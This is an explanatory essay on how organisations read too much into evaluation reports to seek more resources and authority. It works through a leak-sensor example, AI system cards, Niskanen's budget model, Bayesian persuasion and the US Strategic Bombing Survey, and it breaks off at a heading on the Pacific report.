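# How evaluation reports are used to justify more resources and more organisational power

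## What counts as reading too much into an evaluation

An evaluation report is a written assessment of how well a programme, weapon, project or AI model performs, or how dangerous it is. Health agencies evaluate vaccination campaigns, armies evaluate bombers, and AI companies evaluate their own models. Few of the people who act on such a report watched the test. Ministers, boards and legislatures usually receive a summary, often with a request for more money, more staff, a new legal power, or control over work that somebody else does now. The organisation making the request is frequently the one that ran the test.

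Some of these requests follow from the findings, but others go beyond what the findings support. Telling them apart takes careful reading, because reports and press releases tend to conflate four separate things.

### From measurement to request

A measurement is what somebody counted or recorded. An interpretation is a statement of what the measurement means in its setting. A recommendation is advice about what to do. A request is an organisation's bid to receive particular resources or authority.

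*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) separates the early steps of this chain with an example from mathematics. An AI system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a measurement. Concluding that the system is proficient in competition-level algebra is an interpretation, and a fairly safe one. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. Claiming that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning therefore needs far more support, since human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, and olympiad problems reveal little about either.

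Educational testers have worked with this rule for decades. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, held that the kind of evidence a tester must collect depends on the interpretation the tester wants to make. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026), in *The argument-based approach to validity*, still find it necessary to tell health researchers that validity belongs to a reading of a measure's scores in a particular context, not to the measure itself.

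Recommending whether to continue, expand or close a programme requires information that a study of its effectiveness does not contain. The US public health agency, the CDC, treated recommendations as distinct from interpretation in its 1999 framework for evaluating health programmes. A programme may reduce the risk of a disease and still not deserve to continue, because other priorities compete for the money or an alternative works too. In its revised framework, the CDC (2024) separates analysis, interpretation and recommendation, and tells evaluators to state the limitations alongside each.

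A request differs from a recommendation mainly in who makes it. An evaluator who recommends longer clinic hours may not work at the clinic, but the director who requests the budget for them does work there.

### Overreach, and why growth does not prove it

A request for resources or authority overreaches when it depends on a stronger or wider claim than the evaluation established, regardless of the asker's motive or the sum requested.

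A speaker's motive is a poor guide to whether they have read too much into an evaluation. The UK's Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which oversees the use of official figures in public debate, tried including intention in its definition of misleading statistics but gave up because intention was hard to establish and likely to start needless quarrels. OSR's *A new definition* covers figures that "communicate a descriptive statement that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support", even though the statement is otherwise accurate. If interest rates dipped from March to April but stayed above their January level, "rates fell in April" is true, but "rates are falling" may mislead. OSR limits the definition to descriptive statements because no statistic can refute a view about what ought to happen, such as "We should have a bigger budget". But that view nearly always rests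 on descriptive claims that can be checked, for instance that a method works or that no existing team could do the job.

An organisation that grows after a good evaluation may be using the evaluation as intended. A clinic whose trial succeeds should probably treat more patients. Budgets also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a new law or a war, and a request that overstates the evidence can be refused, so growth alone doesn't show whether anyone read too much into an evaluation. Even thin evidence can justify a large request when waiting is dangerous. Engineers who put the chance of a dam failing between 2% and 20% can honestly ask for the money to repair it, as long as they present the failure as possible rather than certain.

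Making a stronger claim is overreach if the support for it hasn't grown too. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026), a conceptual paper on AI-generated scholarship, describes how this happens. In what Jing calls standing substitution, a genuine pass on a limited test becomes the main justification for a stronger claim, nobody adds comparable new evidence, and people stop limiting their claims to what the original test covered. In a warranted elevation, the claim may grow just as much, but it is supported by new material, independent review and an argument connecting the old claim to the new one.

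### An invented example

In this made-up example, a water utility tests a sensor for locating leaks in buried pipe. Technicians lay a length of plastic pipe in sand, open a small leak and search for it with the sensor. The sensor finds the leak in 6 of 20 trials.

That is a success rate of 30%, from very few trials. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express how uncertain such a proportion is. For an observed proportion p in n trials, its two ends are

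(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.3 and n = 20 this comes to 0.332 ± 0.187, or about 15% to 52%. A method of this kind captures the true rate in roughly 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. So the sensor may find one leak in seven, or it may find half of them.

The utility's newsletter then reports that the sensor *works*. If "works" means only that the sensor can find a leak, six finds are strong evidence. Most readers will take it to mean that the sensor works well enough to use, which assumes that finding 30% of leaks, or whatever the true figure is, is better than the alternative. The trial included no standard for "enough", and a crew with listening rods might find 60%. The technicians also didn't run the sensor over pipe without leaks, so nobody knows how often it raises a false alarm.

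A month later the head of engineering tells the board that the sensor *will work at scale*. This claim assumes that 20 trials in sand resemble thousands of kilometres of old iron main under traffic, and that ordinary crews will do as well as the technicians did. The Wilson interval can't support either assumption, because it covers only chance variation among trials of the same kind. More such trials wouldn't help either. Finding the pipe 600 times in 2,000 attempts would narrow the interval to 28% to 32%, but iron mains would still be untested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about a much stronger design. A sound randomised trial can establish that access to an AI tool caused a change among its participants, but that result alone does not justify a conclusion about other populations, tasks or organisations.

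Finally, the utility says in its budget submission that leak detection needs a new division. This relies on assumptions that the trial did not test: that the existing maintenance department could not run the sensors, that hiring a contractor would cost more, and that replacing the oldest pipes would be a worse use of the money.

The utility could instead use the same six finds to support a request for money to run 80 more trials on live mains, comparing the sensor with a crew using listening rods. It would need to claim only that the sensor sometimes finds leaks and that nobody yet knows how often. If the rate stayed at 30% over 100 comparable trials, the interval would shrink to about 22% to 40%. There is nothing wrong with asking for more money on this basis after an inconclusive test.

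### Seven reframing moves

The utility justified its new division by rewording the findings of its trial. There are other ways to read too much into an evaluation, and a single request may use several of them.

| Move | What happens | With the leak sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | Someone repeats a finding without its error range, conditions or stated limits. | "Finds 30% of leaks", with no interval and no mention of sand. |
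| Widened scope | Someone restates a result about what the testers tested as a result about what they did not test. | Trials on plastic pipe become a fact about iron mains. |
| Possibility stated as forecast | "Could be achieved in principle" turns into "will be achieved by a date". | "Could one day survey the network" becomes "will survey the network within three years". |
| Input chosen for the result | Someone picks a question, baseline or parameter because it yields the wanted conclusion. | The team counts any mark within five metres as a find, having seen that a one-metre rule leaves only two. |
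| Two-way argument for growth | Good results deserve more money, and bad results show a need for more money. | Six finds show promise. One find would have shown that the project lacked staff. |
| Rival comparison | The finding obliges the organisation to expand because a competitor otherwise will. | "The next city is already buying these." |
| Blocked correction | A more cautious reading exists inside the organisation but does not reach the people who decide. | A technician's memo about the sand stops at her manager's desk. |

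A reader can catch a dropped qualifier by comparing the claim with the original report. Publishing a caveat does not stop others from ignoring it. The UK Health Security Agency had warned against simple comparisons between groups in its data, but a broadcast programme made one anyway. The High Court, in a judgment that OSR's *Whose line is it anyway?* discusses, backed the broadcasting regulator's right to intervene. Checking the figures may not reveal that a claim goes beyond the scope of the evaluation, because the figures may be correct. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that operators of AI systems already in use can measure something consistently and report it accurately, and the number may still not identify the capability that an evaluator wants to compare.

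It is harder to detect when someone has chosen an input to get a particular result, because the choice is made before the number is calculated and the report may not show it. One way to check is to calculate closely related figures. OSR's *Misleadingness* treats reliance on one metric as a risk factor when related metrics would not support the claim.

A competitor is sometimes a good reason for an organisation to expand. But a request to expand on those grounds needs evidence about the competitor, and an evaluation of the organisation's own product is unlikely to provide it.

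### Three tests for overreach

*Would the opposite result have led to the same request?* If the utility would have asked for its division whether the trial produced one find in 20 or 19, the trial doesn't support the request, and citing it makes the request look better supported than it is. The request may still be justified for other reasons, such as leaks draining the reservoir, but the utility should then rely on those reasons. Money to repair a failing programme and money to copy a successful one count as different requests, even when the sums match. People also answer this question generously about themselves once they know the result. To avoid this, the CDC framework suggests that before the study begins, evaluators show its intended users made-up results, including negative ones, and ask what they would decide in each case. If the users say that the evidence would be incomplete and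 they would take no action, the evaluators should redesign the study.

*Did the evaluators endorse the stronger claim?* This is usually the easiest of the three questions to check, because evaluators tend to write down the limits of their results. If a report limits its result to plastic pipe in sand and the budget submission cites it for the whole network, the submission claims more than the people who know the test best claimed. The stronger claim may still be warranted when the evaluators are silent or reluctant, because an outsider may have combined the result with evidence they never saw. Their endorsement counts for less when they work for the organisation that will receive the money.

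*Was a correction possible?* Correction requires someone who can notice that the claim goes beyond the evidence, tell the people who decide, and get the request reduced as a result. A technician who spots the problem and can write to the board meets the first two conditions, but not the third if the board has already announced the new division. Outsiders seldom see enough to judge this when the request is made, and usually have to rely on internal memos, testimony or an inquiry years later.

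A request may fail one test for an innocent reason, but it is clearly overreach if the organisation would have made it whatever the evaluation found, the evaluators declined to support it, and no internal objection could have changed it.

### Capability evaluations, risk evaluations and system cards

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, in areas such as mathematics, legal reasoning or deception. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from an impact evaluation, which measures what happens when people use a system in the world. The paper also lists what a capability result depends on, and someone citing the result can leave out any of these qualifiers: the exact version of the model, the wording of the prompts, the tools available to the model, the scoring rule, and the compute budget, meaning the hardware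 and running time the testers allow.

A cautious reading of a capability test can also be wrong, because some errors understate what a model can do. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that this can happen when testers give a model fewer attempts, less compute or weaker tools than later users will have.

A risk evaluation assesses the harm a model could cause, given its capabilities and safeguards. (International risk standards use the phrase more narrowly, for the step in which an organisation compares its estimated risk with the level it had already decided to accept.) Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and a capability test measures neither. A model that can write working attack software poses a different risk if anyone may use it than if only a few vetted researchers may. Ziosi and colleagues write that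 capability results alone cannot express risk. They add that developers have little guidance on how to estimate risk from capability results, although companies already use these results to decide when to add safeguards or delay a release.

A system card is the report an AI developer writes and publishes with a model, giving its test results and risk judgements. Government institutes and private organisations may contribute tests, but these outside evaluators vary in how independent they are. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose the supposedly external assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. With a system card, then, the company that built the model may also have tested it, interpreted the results and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

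*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), recommends that policymakers ask what exactly a developer claims its AI model can do, what it tested, and whether the two match. The brief argues that investment and regulatory decisions already rest on doubtful readings of test scores. Its questions cover only the interpretation of the results. A request for more resources or power based on that interpretation may appear in a separate document, such as a funding announcement or testimony to a legislature, so a reader who wants to judge the request has to read the two together.

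## Theories of why organisations turn findings into requests

A water utility that records six finds in 20 trials does not have to ask for a new division. Economists explain why its managers might still ask by pointing to what managers gain from a larger budget. Sociologists doubt that growth is always the aim and argue that organisations often collect reports to look competent. Game theorists mostly set motive aside and work out how far an organisation can sway a careful funder without lying.

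### The budget-maximising bureau

According to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013), economists in the 1960s usually assumed that officials intervened selflessly to correct market failures. Niskanen (1968), in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, assumed instead that the head of a public bureau tries to maximise its total budget. He argued that salary, perks, reputation, power and patronage all rise with the budget, as does the ability to change things. An official who cares little for money and sincerely wants to do good will therefore behave in much the same way.

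He also assumes that a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a total budget, take it or leave it, rather than selling by the unit as a shop does. In this bargain, the head of the bureau knows how much the legislature values the programme, but the legislature doesn't know how little it could cost.

Let Q be the bureau's output. The most that the legislature would pay for it is

B = aQ − bQ²

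where a is the value of the very first unit and b sets how quickly further units lose value. The lowest cost of producing Q is

C = cQ + dQ²

Niskanen writes b/2 where this version has b, but this doesn't affect the argument. With a = 100, b = 1, c = 40 and d = 1, one more unit is worth 100 − 2Q and costs 40 + 2Q. These are equal at Q = 15, which is the efficient output because every unit after that costs more than it is worth. Fifteen units are worth 1,275 and cost 825, so the public could gain 450.

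The head of the bureau is looking at B alone. B keeps rising until Q reaches 50, but 50 units would cost 4,500 and bring in only 2,500. The bureau can expand only as long as its budget covers its costs, so it stops where the two meet:

aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², which gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d) = 60/2 = 30

At 30 units, the budget and the cost are both 2,100. The bureau produces twice the efficient output, and its last unit costs 100 but is worth 40. Losses on the second 15 units cancel the 450 gained on the first 15. An auditor would find nothing wrong, because the bureau makes its 30 units as cheaply as anyone could and the waste comes from making too many.

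Friedman's *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* explains that, in the model, the legislature doesn't simply order 15 units because the bureau exaggerates the cost of any smaller programme. In this example, the bureau would have to convince legislators that 15 units cost nearly 1,275.

Ordinary waste appears only when production is cheap relative to demand. If each unit cost a flat 40, the bureau would stop at 50 units, because more output would no longer raise its budget. It would then receive 2,500 for work that costs 2,000. Niskanen warned that an analyst looking for the extra 500 should expect no help from the bureau.

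An evaluation report matters in this model because it can change how much the legislature thinks a unit of output is worth. Niskanen expected bureaucrats to spend a significant part of their time on promotion, including appeals to public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met regardless of cost. Suppose a favourable evaluation raises legislators' estimate of a from 100 to 120. Output rises to 40 and the budget to 3,200, so a 20% higher valuation produces a 52% larger budget. If the true value is still 100, those 40 units are worth only 2,400, and the public has lost 800 because of a claim that the evaluation did not establish.

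### Objections and tests

The bureau does well in this account partly because the legislature bargains badly. *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (Gill, 2021), a survey first published in 1995, reviews the models that later theorists built to correct this portrayal of the legislature.

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal pointed out in 1978 that a legislature which refuses a bureau's offer may keep last year's programme rather than end up with nothing. Suppose that programme was 10 units, which cost 500 and are worth 900 to the legislature. Refusing then gives the legislature a surplus of 400, so it will accept only an offer that leaves it at least as much. The largest such offer is 20 units for 1,200, compared with 30 units for 2,100 if refusing left it with no surplus. The bureau therefore has a reason to disparage last year's programme. If its officials can persuade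 legislators that the programme was worth no more than it cost because it was too small, refusing no longer offers a surplus and the bureau can again get all 30 units. This is one explanation for why bad results so easily become an argument for more money.

Miller and Moe kept the assumption that officials maximise their budgets but changed the rules of oversight. In one of their cases, the legislature hides how much it wants the service and offers a fixed price per unit. With the numbers above, a bureau seeking the biggest budget that covers its costs will produce until its average cost, 40 + Q, reaches that price. A legislature that knows the cost schedule does best to offer 55, which buys the efficient output of 15 units for 825, even though the bureau still wants the biggest budget it can get. Miller and Moe concluded that the growth of government depends mainly on how legislatures organise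 themselves and supervise bureaus, rather than on officials' desire for bigger budgets.

Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen's 1985 model added punishment for agencies that lie about their costs. A bigger lie is more likely to be caught, and Gill notes that risk-averse agency heads therefore exaggerate less or not at all. The model also helps explain why legislators need reports. A member of Congress can find out what a tank should cost, but needs an expert, who probably works at the Department of Defense, to judge how much security one more tank provides.

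In 1975 Niskanen stopped assuming that officials pursue the total budget. He now had them pursue the discretionary budget, which is whatever is left after the cost of production, according to the summary in adambrown.info's *Bureaucrats and Politicians*. In the worked example, this change removes the oversupply. The gap between B and C is widest at 15 units, which is the efficient amount. An official who wanted that gap would produce 15 units, charge 1,275 for them and spend the extra 450 on comfortable offices or favourite projects.

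Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, disputed the idea that senior officials seek bigger budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he argued that they gain little from an increase, because much of the money passes straight through to contractors, benefit claimants or other public bodies. Senior officials also do the hard work of winning the increase, while the new posts and easier promotions go mostly to their juniors. On his account, they want interesting work close to ministers in a small, high-status office. They try to shape their bureau to provide it, and will happily hand routine services to others, along with the staff and the money. Such an official may still read too much into an evaluation, but is more likely to use it to ask for influence than for a bigger payroll.

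Niskanen proposed testing his theory by comparing public bureaus with private firms in the same line of work, such as hospitals or refuse collection, but admitted that this would be difficult. A public hospital with private competitors may behave well because of them, and the Department of Defense has no private equivalent. Researchers mostly tested the theory's assumptions instead. The studies that André Blais and Stéphane Dion collected in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat* (1991) broadly support the claim that bureaus ask for more than they had, but give much weaker support to the claim that officials' pay and careers depend on growth. Julie Dolan's *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat?* (2002) compared senior US federal executives with the general public and found that the executives wanted less spending in most areas. These survey answers don't show what the executives request for their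 own bureaus. Still, there is better evidence that bureaus will ask for more than that they will get twice what they should.

### Reports that nobody needs for the decision

In the 1970s, researchers who study evaluations noticed that reports often don't change decisions, although economists treat them as if they do.

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven ways of using research in a 1979 article, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Most people imagine the one in which officials face a problem, commission a study and act on the answer. Weiss called this expectation "wildly optimistic". It requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to make it, a question that information can settle, and clear findings that arrive on time and offend no strong political interest. More often,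 she thought, ideas from research gradually change how people think about an issue. In an earlier article, which Conaway discusses in *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Weiss wrote that officials use research less to reach solutions than "to orient themselves to problems".

Two of Weiss's categories of research use bear directly on requests. In the political model, officials have already taken a position and pick up research that supports it. She did not condemn this, since research with committed supporters is more likely to affect the outcome. In the tactical model, the findings hardly matter. An agency can deflect criticism by pointing to a study under way, or gain prestige by working with famous researchers. It can also fund so many academics that they rally to its defence when Congress reviews its appropriations. This last tactic doesn't require anyone to misstate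 a result, so checking the agency's claims against its reports would not reveal it.

Martha Feldman and James March examined a related puzzle in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981). Organisations gather more information than they use, and then ask for more. People collect evidence for a decision after making it, and complain that they lack information while ignoring what they have. This behaviour makes no sense if managers spend time and money on information in order to make better decisions.

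Part of their explanation is about blame. A manager who decides without a report and turns out to be wrong looks negligent, whereas few people are criticised for commissioning a report they turned out not to need. The department that gathers the information is also often not the one that pays for it. The rest of their explanation is symbolic. In societies that admire rational choice, managers demonstrate good judgement by asking for information, because other people can see the request more easily than the judgement itself. As a result, according to the blog Eight to Late (2012), the volume of information becomes a measure of competence.

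### Boswell on legitimising and substantiating use

Feldman and March explain why organisations display knowledge, but not which organisations will do it most. Boswell (2008), in *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, tried to state the conditions under which they do so, and distinguished three uses of research. In instrumental use, an organisation draws on research to do its job better. In legitimising use, it shows that it has expertise in order to raise its standing, which can support its claim to resources or to control of a policy area. In substantiating use, it cites research to back a position it already holds.

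Boswell borrows a distinction from the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson. People judge an *action organisation*, such as a road-building agency, by its results, and a *political organisation* by what it says and decides. Boswell argues that both kinds are more likely to use knowledge when they feel insecure about their survival or their share of resources.

| Use | When Boswell expects it | What an observer would see |
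|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | An action organisation recognises a gap in its own knowledge. | Topics follow performance targets. Decision-makers read the findings. Nobody makes much effort to publicise them. |
| Legitimising | A political organisation works among people who respect expertise and agree that knowledge is lacking. | Decision-makers have loose ties to the researchers. The organisation publicises the research widely. |
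| Substantiating | Opponents contest the policy and accept evidence as a way to settle the dispute. | Topics follow the lines of the dispute. The organisation publicises the helpful findings. |

Boswell applied this to the European Commission's directorate for justice, liberty and security, which handled immigration. The directorate had rivals inside the Commission, faced governments that resented its involvement, and had little part in carrying out the policies it proposed. In 2002 it founded the European Migration Network, officially to supply research and data that would improve EU policy. She interviewed nine officials, collected questionnaires from ten, sat in on three meetings and read the documents.

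At first the directorate had no clear idea what the network should study. EU leaders had called for such a body, and officials wanted it to look scientific, so they planned a network of reputable independent researchers. But governments preferred to appoint their own officials. The first major study covered the impact of immigration on Europe's societies, a topic that even a Commission official called an "unfortunate choice". National reports varied greatly and many came in late. The Commission cancelled a launch in summer 2005 and published a heavily edited version of the study in March 2006.

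The network's later studies covered narrower topics that were closer to upcoming decisions, but one on asylum reception appeared when the relevant directive was already in force. Few officials outside the group running the network knew its studies existed. The Commission still paid for what one official described as "nice shiny looking brochures" and sent them to members of the European Parliament. At the time, the Commission was about to negotiate the network's legal basis, and a planned conference was a chance to promote the network to policymakers.

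Boswell concluded that the network's main function in its early years was legitimacy. From about 2004, senior managers also thought that having national officials study a sensitive subject together, such as migrant workers in health care, might get their governments used to the idea of a common policy. The staff who ran the network continued to describe it as an aid to better policy, and may well have believed this. People in the same organisation can have different ideas of what a report is for, so it is hard to attribute a request to a single motive.

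Her evidence is thin, as she acknowledges. She chose a case in which symbolic use was especially likely and called the study a "plausibility probe", which can show that something happens but not how often. *Evaluation Use in Evaluation Systems* (Højlund 2015) offers a broader check, using 58 interviews and more than 100 documents to examine whether the Commission used the evaluations that consultants wrote for it. Højlund found that the Commission evaluated mainly to show that it was accountable. Officials did use the findings, usually for small changes in procedure. The Commission could normally alter a programme only when designing its successor, which was also when it needed a credible, independent evaluation to strengthen its proposal. Officials could therefore learn from an evaluation and use it to promote the new programme at about the same time.

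Theorists disagree about whether an organisation like this is really after power. Boswell (2009), in *The symbolic functions of knowledge*, rejects the idea that officials use knowledge symbolically as part of a calculated plan to expand. They may do it out of habit, because that is how serious organisations behave. Resource dependence theorists are closer to the economists, holding that organisations use evaluations to promote themselves to whoever controls the money. Kupiec, Celińska-Janowicz and Pattyn (2023), in *Understanding evaluation use from an organisational perspective*, reviewed these theories and found that their predictions sometimes differ and don't always fit the evidence.

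### Winning approval with a true report

A funder may approve a request even when it knows that the organisation wants money and has chosen its evidence accordingly. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that this need not be a mistake. The paper's example involves a prosecutor and a judge, but the same numbers apply to an organisation and its funder.

Suppose a funder and an organisation both know that a project has a 0.3 probability of being worthwhile. The funder will approve it if the evidence raises that probability to at least 0.5. The organisation wants approval whether or not the project is worthwhile. It can choose which test to run but must report the result truthfully. The funder always refuses if there is no test, and approves 30% of the time if the test is perfect.

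The organisation can do better with a lenient test. Let every worthwhile project pass, and let a bad project pass with probability x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a project which passed is worthwhile is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

The funder approves if this is at least 0.5, which requires 0.3 + 0.7x ≤ 0.6, or x ≤ 3/7. The organisation sets x at exactly 3/7. The chance of a pass, and so of approval, is then

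0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Out of 100 such projects, the 30 good ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. The funder approves 60 projects, knowing that half are bad.

No truthful test can win approval for more than 60% of projects. A test can raise the funder's belief that a project is good on some occasions only by lowering it on others, because the average must stay at 0.3. Every approval needs a belief of at least 0.5, so the share of approvals times 0.5 cannot exceed 0.3. The lenient test reaches this limit because a project that fails is certainly bad, and a pass raises the funder's belief only to 0.5, the minimum for approval.

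If the funder regards wrongly approving and wrongly refusing a project as equally bad, it gains nothing from the test, because it makes 30 mistakes in 100 with it and would have made 30 by refusing everything. A funder that insisted on a 0.75 probability that a project is good would force the organisation to cut x to 1/7, which would make the test more accurate. Approvals would then fall to 40, of which 10 would be bad.

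The funder has not been misled, because it correctly believes that a pass means a 50% chance. But if the organisation says in its request only that the project "passed its evaluation", a legislator who doesn't know the false-pass rate may think the project is nearly certain to work. An organisation can therefore strengthen its case considerably by choosing the test, and even more if somebody then leaves out the false-pass rate.

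The model requires the organisation to stick to its test and report whatever comes out. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this is roughly true, such as clinical trials that researchers must register in advance, and studies that tobacco companies commission from outsiders and could not easily suppress. They also prove that being free to conceal or distort results would not help the organisation, because a reader as rational as the one in the model would discount for it.

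*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines what happens when the body that reports can't be fully trusted, using the example of a central bank whose message a political leader may replace. In the funding example, suppose that managers sometimes overwrite the test's verdict with a pass. If they do so no more than 3/7 of the time, the organisation can compensate with a stricter official test and still win 60% of its requests. Beyond 3/7, even a perfect official test can't make a pass convincing, and approvals drop to zero. An organisation's credibility might therefore decline with very little effect on its approvals until they suddenly stop.

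Both sides also need to know the odds that a project is worthwhile before it is evaluated, which is a demanding requirement. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If a funder approves any project it considers at least 50% likely to be worthwhile, a 40% approval rate is compatible with anything from 20% to 70% of projects being worthwhile. An organisation that designs its test around the approval rate may therefore easily misjudge how lenient the test can be.

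### When silence counts as bad news

An older result is more encouraging for funders. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered an organisation that already has its results and can withhold them but can't lie about them. They argued that it will publish nearly everything if readers are sceptical enough.

In a simple example, ten organisations have evaluation scores from 1 to 10, one at each score, and a funder pays each according to the score it expects. If none of them publishes, the funder expects the average, 5.5. Organisations with 6 or more would get more money by publishing, so they do. The funder now knows that the silent ones average 3, so those with 4 and 5 publish too. The remaining three average 2, so the organisation with 3 publishes, and then the one with 2. Only the worst stays silent, and the funder knows its score is 1.

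This chain holds only if publishing costs little, everybody agrees on which results are good, and the funder can check what the organisation publishes and thinks the argument through. The funder must also know that the results exist. Suppose that half of all organisations never ran an evaluation. A silent organisation may then have no results to publish, so the chain stops early. Organisations with scores of 1 to 4 stay silent because the funder cannot tell them apart from the untested ones, and the funder reasonably values any silent organisation at about 4.6.

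That last condition often fails in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants played a game in which a sender with private information could reveal it or stay silent, and a receiver had to respond. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and those who withheld more did so in line with their predictions. A VoxEU column concluded that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

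A laboratory game is simpler than a budget hearing, and legislators have staff who can ask what happened to last year's evaluation. But legislators seldom get the quick, repeated feedback that made the game's players more sceptical, because years may pass before anyone learns what a missing report contained.

A funder who assumes the worst whenever an organisation withholds a result can still be misled by a lenient test. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider an organisation that sees its result privately and may withhold it, and a funder who knows which test was run and can verify anything the organisation reports. The approval rate is still 60%. Readers who demand every result will get them all, but many will be passes that provide little evidence.

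### Where the theories disagree

Nearly all of these theories are consistent with an organisation publishing a good evaluation and asking for more money, but they differ in what they predict about less typical behaviour.

An official who wanted to maximise their budget would welcome dull, expensive programmes as readily as interesting ones, because both add to the budget. Dunleavy expects senior officials to give the dull ones away. A department that cites a review to win a say over other departments' work, while shedding half its own staff, fits his prediction and is hard to explain as budget maximising.

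Feldman and March's theory can explain why an organisation keeps commissioning reports that neither its managers nor its funders read. A report that changes nobody's mind is worthless to a budget-maximiser and can't win approval in the persuasion model. Weiss's idea of tactical use can also explain unread reports, but it predicts more specifically that the researchers will defend the agency's budget even when their own results were unflattering.

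Boswell's account implies that an organisation will advertise its research most when its remit is under threat, even if the research is no better than before. It will stress who did the work and how independent they were if it seeks legitimacy, but quote particular findings if it wants to win an argument. Boswell (2014), in *Research impact on policy-making is often understood in instrumentalist terms*, adds that officials who have changed a policy because of research have little reason to mention it, so public documents will make symbolic use look more common than it is.

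The persuasion model predicts that when an organisation designs its own test for a doubtful funder, a failure will be almost conclusive evidence and a pass will be weak evidence. It also predicts that the test will get tougher if the funder raises its standard. The disclosure result implies that organisations with sceptical readers will withhold only their very worst findings. If readers are as trusting as many of the players in Jin and colleagues' experiment, organisations should withhold mediocre findings as well.

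## Military surveys used to argue for larger forces, 1944 to 1957

Outsiders rarely learn what an organisation wanted when it ordered an evaluation. The American military surveys of the 1940s and 1950s are an exception, because historians can now read the letters, drafts and minutes behind them. In some of these papers, written before anybody had collected the evidence, officers discuss how a report should benefit their service.

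### How the Strategic Bombing Survey began

The United States had no separate air force until 1947. The Army Air Forces (AAF) belonged to the army, and its leaders wanted independence. They based their case partly on the theory that bombers could cripple the industries that kept an enemy fighting, and would do so best under independent air commanders.

In autumn 1943 General Henry Arnold, who led the AAF, put a version of this theory to a committee of eminent outside historians, asking whether bombing could force Germany out of the war in the first three months of 1944. *Investigating Oneself* (Gentile, 2000) recounts that the historians said no, and suggested that bombers would do better to attack German morale than German industry. Arnold passed their report to President Roosevelt, but his own chief planner complained of "a cold, factual, unimaginative report by professional historians".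 For its next evaluation, the AAF turned to industrialists, economists and technical experts.

*The United States Strategic Bombing Survey and Air Force Doctrine* (McMullen, 2001) traces the idea for the survey to two Army Air Forces staff offices in March 1944. Roosevelt requested the survey in September, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson set it up on 3 November. It had posts for 300 civilians, 350 officers and 500 enlisted men. Franklin D'Olier, the president of the Prudential insurance company, chaired it, and its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, the lawyer George Ball and the financier Paul Nitze. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that the recruiter told Nitze he was "looking for people who don't know anything about airpower".

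Arnold explained the choice of civilians in a letter that McMullen quotes, saying they would form an "impartial authority" whose findings would carry weight outside the AAF. This is what Boswell calls legitimising use, although a survey commissioned for its prestige can still be accurate. Stimson wrote to D'Olier that the findings would help in "planning the future development of the U.S. Air Forces", so the directors knew from the start that money and organisation might depend on their conclusions.

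### What the European report concluded

Survey teams followed the Allied armies into Germany so closely that four members died. They found official records in barns, in a hen house and twice in coffins, and interrogated nearly all the surviving German leaders. They produced about 200 detailed reports on Europe, but most people who cited the survey relied on a short summary from September 1945. The Air Force later reprinted this summary with its Pacific counterpart as United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1987).

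The directors' best-known sentence was "Allied air power was decisive in the war in Western Europe." They explained that air power had helped the navies defeat the U-boats, made the invasion possible and brought the German war economy close to collapse. They added that Allied troops had overrun the enemy's front lines before the full effects of this collapse reached them. "Decisive" therefore meant that air power had played a large part in a joint victory, not that bombers had won the war on their own or could have done so.

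The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) also contained much that was awkward for airmen. Only about 20% of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, although airmen had boasted of "pickle barrel" accuracy before the war. In October 1943, 62 of the 228 bombers that attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt did not return. The AAF then suspended unescorted raids deep into Germany, which its planners had thought bombers could fight their way through. Attacks in February 1944 damaged or destroyed 75% of the buildings at the fighter factories they hit, yet by March German fighter output was far above its February level. German morale fell, but most people kept working.

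The survey also criticised the choice of targets. Planners had spared Germany's power stations because they assumed that the grid could make up local losses. The directors found that destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40% of generating capacity, and that the Germans had feared this. Airmen could take the criticism as support for the theory of bombing industry, since it implied that such attacks would have worked even better with better targets. Gentile points out that the survey's harshest judgement of bombing's effects concerned the British raids on cities, which American doctrine had never favoured.

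The directors warned readers not to assume that what had worked in Europe would work elsewhere. They called it a dangerous mistake to expect the same policies to win another war.

### The Pacific report and the early surrender

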